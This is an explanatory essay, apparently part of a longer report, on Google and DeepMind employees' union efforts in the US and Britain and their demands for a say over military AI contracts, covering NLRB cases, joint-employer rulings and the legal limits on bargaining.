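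A right to refuse is the most promising demand, because it concerns assignments and discipline. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that organizers at Google DeepMind's London office, who work under British law, want one in their own agreement. In the US, refusing without such a clause is risky, because the NLRB generally treats workers who refuse some tasks but continue with others as being on a partial strike, which the law doesn't protect. The law would protect a full strike over assignments, but Google could hire permanent replacements.

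Google could also agree to let staff veto customers, since the law allows such a clause. The union couldn't insist on one, but in practice it could hold out for higher pay and let management know that it would settle in return for the veto. This would take a great deal of leverage. AWU has no bargaining rights for Google's engineers, so at present it can't require the company to discuss even the workload.

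### The firings of 2019 and 2024

Google fired a fifth activist, Kathryn Spiers, soon after the Thanksgiving Four. She had created a pop-up that told colleagues about their labour rights. CWA helped bring the dismissals before the NLRB. In December 2020 the agency's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, filed a complaint over the firings of Spiers and Laurence Berland. The complaint left out the other three, who had protested against Google's work with Customs and Border Protection, as KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize* reported.

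By September 2021 the NLRB was prosecuting those firings too, according to Fortune (2021). The agency probably changed its position because there was a new president and new leadership in the general counsel's office, since the statute was still the same. Google denied wrongdoing throughout and said the employees had seriously violated its policies.

The NLRB never ruled on whether the law protected the protest. Berland settled in July 2021. Hearings in the remaining cases ran for weeks, then stopped because of a dispute over whether the agency could make Kent Walker, Google's legal chief, testify. The other four settled in March 2022 on undisclosed terms, and the judge dismissed the case. Their lawyer told the reporters Dave and Love that her clients were emotionally exhausted. Spiers said afterwards that "there is no real recourse" (quoted in Masmoudi, 2022). The NLRB's *Google, LLC and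 Alphabet Inc., a single employer* (2019) docket lists the case and six related ones as closed.

The same question came up in April 2024 over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Workers held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and Google fired about 50 people, by the count of the protest group No Tech for Apartheid. The fired workers filed a charge with the NLRB on 29 April. They described the protest as "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work" (quoted in Claims Journal). According to The Washington Post's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board* (2024), they argued that their working conditions include building software that Google sells to governments.

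This is a reasonable argument for engineers, because a new contract can change what they work on. But if the NLRB accepted it without limits, almost any objection to a customer would count as a dispute over working conditions. The *Eastex* Court seems to have wanted to avoid that sort of result.

Google's other defence concerns the employees' conduct, which a spokesperson described to National Review as "disrupting and occupying work spaces". The sit-in lasted ten hours, and police arrested at least nine people. Workers can lose the law's protection because of how they protest, even if the subject of the protest is protected. This defence looks weaker when applied to anyone who took no part, and the charge covers "perceived participation" as well as actual participation.

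The docket for the NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), almost certainly the Nimbus case given its date and allegation, lists the charge as open and shows no later filings. The outlook for the workers has worsened. In a memo on a similar case, an NLRB attorney concluded that Microsoft's firing of two organizers of a protest against the war in Gaza was lawful because the event wasn't clearly enough tied to their work, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. The memo isn't a board ruling, and the Google workers can argue that they were protesting a particular contract their employer held. But the board's Republican majority has also abolished tests that gave workers leeway for outbursts during protected action, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported, and may reconsider other precedents.

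### Bargaining through Google's suppliers

AWU has won bargaining rights for some small groups of contract workers through ordinary majority elections. The first were Google Fiber retail staff in Kansas City, who voted 9 to 1 for the union in March 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. Their petition named a supplier, BDS Connected Solutions, as the employer. To make Google bargain as well, contract workers have to show that it is their joint employer, which depends on how much it controls matters such as their pay, hours and supervision.

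A team in Austin, Texas, that maintained data for YouTube Music never got to bargain with Google, even though an NLRB official found in March 2023 that Google was their joint employer. The team worked for Cognizant, an outsourcing company. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson recounts the dispute in *Alphabet Workers Union-Communication Workers v. NLRB* (2025), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The team voted 41 to 0 for AWU in April 2023. Google and Cognizant refused to bargain, which is how an employer gets the courts to review a union's certification. In January 2024 the board ordered both companies to negotiate. The contract between the companies expired a month later, and the team lost their jobs. Cognizant now does some of the same work for Google overseas.

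In April 2025 the court held that the case was moot because Google, the customer, had not renewed its contract with Cognizant, the workers' employer, and the two companies were no longer joint employers. It cancelled the board's order, so Google no longer had a duty to bargain with the workers. Henderson called the timing "troubling" because the companies had renewed the contract each year until then, but she found that letting it expire did not amount to manipulating the court. She also noted that Google could write future contracts to avoid becoming a joint employer.

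The other major case involves writers and designers employed by Accenture, a consulting company, to produce Google's online help pages. They began organizing in 2023, after managers asked them to handle obscene prompts for Google's chatbot Bard, so their complaint was partly about the work itself. They voted 26 to 2 to join AWU. A divided NLRB ruled in November 2024 that Google was their joint employer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Jointly Employs Contract Workers, US Labor Board Rules* (2024).

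Google still refused to bargain, and in December 2024 the workers ratified a two-year agreement with Accenture alone. It was AWU's first union contract and covered about 25 people. In *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC, as joint employers* (2026), decided on 8 April, the NLRB ordered Google to bargain too but declined to award the workers compensation for the delay. Google had argued that it stopped setting wage and benefit standards for Accenture's staff in July 2024. The board refused to reopen the question of joint-employer status, which a company can try to escape by giving up control over its contractors' pay.

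Google says it "is not their employer", according to Smith (2026), in *Google Will Appeal NLRB’s Joint Employer Ruling*. Both Google and the union challenged the April decision, and a judicial panel sent the case to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The first agreement is due to expire at about this time. According to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*, the union was already negotiating a second one with Accenture by April 2026, and Google was still refusing to take part.

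Even if the union wins, the board's order requires Google to bargain only over "terms and conditions of employment". Tahlia Kirk, one of the writers, said in a statement from the Alphabet Workers Union (2026) that contract workers "just want to have a say in their benefits and working conditions".

The first agreement reflects those aims. The Alphabet Workers Union says it provides six weeks of severance pay, permanent remote work, protection against dismissal without just cause, and quarterly meetings with managers about tools and working conditions. It also bars Accenture from monitoring keystrokes or mouse movements. Bloomberg Law's *Google Contractors Reach Union Deal Banning Keystroke Monitoring* (2024) reported that a committee lets workers comment on software tools and that management must consider their comments. The committee gives workers real consultation, but only about the software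 they work with.

A worker whom Accenture punished for refusing a task on ethical grounds could use the just-cause clause to challenge the punishment. She might well lose, because US arbitrators usually expect employees to carry out an instruction first and contest it afterwards. None of the published terms mentions Google's customers or what they may do with its products.

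## The demand for a say over military contracts, and the arguments for and against it

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU) can't make Google negotiate over its customers, but it takes positions on them. In December 2025 Google announced that its AI model Gemini would power GenAI.mil, an AI service for the Pentagon's three million staff. The union's elected board replied in *AWU Statement on Google’s Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025) that Google "should not be in the business of war", a phrase from the Maven protests. The board also complained that workers had "no way of knowing which military applications our work will be used for", but it proposed no procedure for telling them.

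The Alphabet Workers Union issued its next statement on 27 February 2026, during the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits from its contract, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on weapons that kill without human oversight, and Anthropic refused. The union said many of its members worried that Google would give in to the same demand (Alphabet Workers Union, 2026). The union's board urged colleagues to join so that workers could "truly have a say" over their working conditions and the impact of their work, but did not explain what form this say would take.

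On the same day, AWU, CWA and groups of Amazon, Microsoft and DeepMind workers issued what they called their first joint statement, which appears in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026). They wanted executives at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to "reject the Pentagon's advances" and to be open with workers about contracts with agencies such as ICE and CBP. The Coalition did not sign, but on 30 March it joined AWU and others in a second statement, which was mainly about legislation. The signatories wanted Congress to stop agencies buying personal data from brokers without a warrant, and to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

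Google signed its classified deal on 27 April by amending an existing Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal lets the military use Google's AI on secret networks for "any lawful government purpose". Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the agreement the next day. AWU does not appear to have issued a statement on this deal, although its earlier statements leave little doubt about its view.

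The 600 or so employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai shortly before the signing made more detailed demands. They asked him to refuse all classified work and disclose Google's current Pentagon contracts. They also wanted a standing ethics board, with employees on it, to evaluate military deals, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026).

### AWU's larger campaign

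AWU's biggest campaign of 2026 was about layoffs. More than 3,800 Google workers had signed its job-security petition by the spring, according to CWA, and union leaders delivered it in July with 4,500 signatures. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reported that they wanted Google to guarantee severance pay, stop using performance quotas, and let people who lose their jobs take severance as extended paid leave.

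The layoffs petition drew more than four times as many signatures as the letter against the classified deal, which about a thousand people signed. Some of the other 3,500 petition signers may also have objected to the deal, but people who fear for their jobs have a good reason not to criticize their employer's customer in writing. Parul Koul, one of the union's leaders, described the workplace as "driven by fear". Severance and quotas, however, are plainly working conditions, which Google would have to negotiate over if it recognized a union. AWU may be sensible to start with these issues, even if its founders had a larger aim.

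### The DeepMind bid

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have made the most specific demands. They want Google to recognize two British unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which is separate from the American CWA. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the CWU members at DeepMind who voted backed the bid. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the unions had not balloted the roughly 1,000 staff they hoped to represent.

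The organizers want Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals decline projects on moral grounds. They also want Google to end its work for the US and Israeli militaries. The demands from both sides of the Atlantic give staff quite different amounts of say:

| Demand | Who makes it | Grade of say |
|---|---|---|
| Reject military work | AWU, joint statement, DeepMind organizers | None: it concerns the outcome |
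| Disclose contracts | Joint statement, April letter | Being informed |
| Ethics board with employees on it | April letter | Consultation, or joint decision if it can block a deal |
| Restore the weapons pledge | DeepMind organizers | None by itself |
| Independent ethics body | DeepMind organizers | Depends on whether staff have seats |
| Decline a project | DeepMind organizers | Right to refuse |

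If Google turned the Pentagon down, workers would still have no role in the next decision, as happened when it dropped Maven. An ethics body made up entirely of outsiders could also restrain management without giving staff a say. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the union might win seats in the company's ethics reviews or even on Alphabet's board, which would be closer to making decisions jointly.

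Google declined on 19 May to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset". Both remarks come from a WIRED report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).

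On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognize a union. The committee must first decide whether the unions have enough support to justify a ballot, and it does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. The organizers expect a vote in the coming months. Steinhorn puts the number of staff at 1,200 and writes that the unions will win if more people vote yes than no.

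### What British law would make Google discuss

DeepMind's management argues that staff could bargain only over holiday pay and hours, according to Steinhorn. This is right about compulsory recognition, except that it leaves out ordinary pay. The Court of Appeal's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) sets out the rule in Schedule A1 to the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. When the Central Arbitration Committee imposes recognition, collective bargaining means "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree to add other matters.

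The Jet2 case shows how broadly those words can apply. The airline had refused to negotiate over most of the pilots' proposals on rostering, partly because the proposals would not give individual pilots contractual rights. Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017) records that the pilots won on appeal and that the court held most of the proposals were within the rule. But it is very hard to see how a sale to the Pentagon relates to hours, as rosters obviously do.

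The right to refuse is a closer case. Elsewhere the same Act defines collective bargaining more broadly, to include the allocation of work and discipline, which would probably cover an engineer who declines a project. But Schedule A1 expressly excludes that definition, so a recognized union in Britain would have a weaker claim here than one in the US, where employers must bargain over assignments and discipline.

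All of the DeepMind organizers' demands therefore depend on Google's agreement, even if the unions win the ballot. Staff could try to win that agreement by striking. A DeepMind developer told The National that staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*). British law protects strikes over more subjects than employers are required to negotiate. These include duties and discipline, so if the union follows the balloting rules, a strike for the right to refuse would be on firmer legal ground than one against the Pentagon contract itself.

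### Responsibility for what the customer does

The case for giving staff a say starts from the claim that people who build a technology share responsibility for its uses. The April letter's signatories wrote that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses (SiliconANGLE, *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, felt this responsibility herself. She stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

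Executives usually answer that defence is a matter for elected governments. Microsoft argued in its 2018 post on the military that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and that a company that withdrew would lose the chance to influence how they used it. Jeff Bezos said in the same month that the US would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Satya Nadella said in 2019 that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected by democracies to protect their freedom. Pentagon officials now go further and say the military should be free to use commercial AI for any legal purpose.

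This is a good argument against letting a few thousand engineers set defence policy, but a poor one against letting an individual engineer decline to take part, because voters can authorize a war without obliging any particular civilian to help with it. It is also weaker for DeepMind's staff in London, many of whom have no vote in US or Israeli elections.

Relying on the law also may not prevent mass surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to such surveillance. The worker groups are not rejecting democratic control, since they want Congress to close this gap, but they don't want to supply the technology while they consider the law inadequate.

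### What staff know

Workers also argue that they understand the technology better than the people buying it. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone, and that Google has not trained or evaluated them for military uses. Military buyers would want to know both facts, but a sales team might not mention the second.

But secrecy undermines this argument. The April signatories warned that harmful uses of classified systems "may occur without our knowledge". Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google itself seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon uses its AI, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). The problem is not confined to classified work. Shaad Hussain, a Cisco engineer, learned that his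 employer supplied Israel's military but could not establish whether his own product was involved, according to Lazare's *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*.

Engineers can know that a model makes mistakes without knowing the target, though. The contract reportedly requires Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, and the people who built those filters could have told management what removing them would do. Such advice is useful before a company signs. Afterwards, an ethics board without security clearances could check very little, so this argument is a much stronger case for consulting staff about the terms than for having them oversee the work.

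Liguori said management had mostly responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust leaders to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web.

### Whether company promises last

In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it had made after Maven less than seven years earlier. WIRED reports that the DeepMind union drive began when the pledge was removed. In Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*, Chadfield describes the campaign as "holding Google to its own ethical standards on AI". For the organizers, the removal shows that a company's promise is worth little if the company can cancel it alone.

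Google's leaders said that circumstances had changed. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. This explains why Google wanted to revise the pledge, and it would be odd to hold a company forever to a policy it wrote in 2018, but management could have consulted staff first and still been free to change it.

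Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider said in April that the company still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The Pentagon contract contains similar language, but experts told Nolan that this language doesn't bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

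Anthropic is an awkward example for the organizers because it had no union, yet its management kept to both of its limits even though the Pentagon cut it off. This suggests that staff need outside pressure mainly when their executives want to abandon a promise, as Google's seem to.

A union agreement might not be much more secure. Collective agreements in Britain are not legally enforceable unless they say in writing that they are meant to be. A right to refuse could become a term of each engineer's contract, and a court could then enforce it. A company-wide pledge on weapons would be much harder to write into an individual's contract, so enforcing it would probably depend on the union's strength.

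### Whom a union speaks for

In Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*, Dave Ward, the CWU's general secretary, said the DeepMind workers were demanding a "greater say over what they produce". He can speak for the members who voted, but it is less clear how many of their colleagues agree, since the unions have not published membership figures and the 98 per cent result came only from people who had already joined. AWU's board went further in February, writing that "tech workers are united" against military work. That is not true, and even Lazare, who sympathizes with the protesters, calls them a small fraction of the workforce.

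Hewett said that Google had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". No DeepMind employee appears to have argued publicly against unionizing under their own name, so it is hard to judge how many are opposed or why. Some colleagues may think the effort is pointless. One anonymous employee told the BBC that these colleagues' attitude was "it's a big company. What do you expect to change?"

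Support for the campaign is hard to measure too. Liguori said that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, and that people feared retaliation. Google told the BBC that it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

A secret ballot would be the fairest way to find out how many staff want a union, but it would not show how many want to end the military contracts, because people could vote for a union because of pay. If the unions want to bargain over which customers the company takes, they should probably ask their members about that separately. The right to refuse work on a contract avoids most of this problem, since a worker who uses it speaks only for herself.

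### Whether refusal changes anything

Liguori thinks AI companies "cannot afford strikes", because their models need constant work by specialists. Steinhorn adds that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has not laid anyone off in years. If they are right, the London staff have more leverage than most of their American colleagues.

The obvious objection to refusing a contract is that another supplier will step in. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to similar ones. The joint statement was an attempt to prevent this by organizing at several companies at once, but Google signed its Pentagon agreement two months later. Companies can also replace workers who leave. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who leave, and called it "a changing of the guard".

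However, suppliers do not all sell on the same terms. OpenAI's deal caused a larger public backlash than Google's, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for it and promised to renegotiate parts. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to offer some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, while Google's did not, but he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. Pressure might still affect what the Pentagon is allowed to do with AI, even if it can't stop the Pentagon from buying it.

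Protest can also end part of a contract. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit was using its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former Microsoft workers, had campaigned against the contracts. The group said the vast majority of the company's sales to Israel's military continued. It's hard to tell how much of the effect came from the group's protests and how much from the news reports.

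Liguori's resignation has not ended Google's Pentagon contract. But according to Steinhorn, it has led the company to consider removing the lifelong ban on criticism from its employment contracts, which would make it easier for her former colleagues to organize. They told Steinhorn they want to unionize now, before the company can claim automation has made researchers replaceable too.
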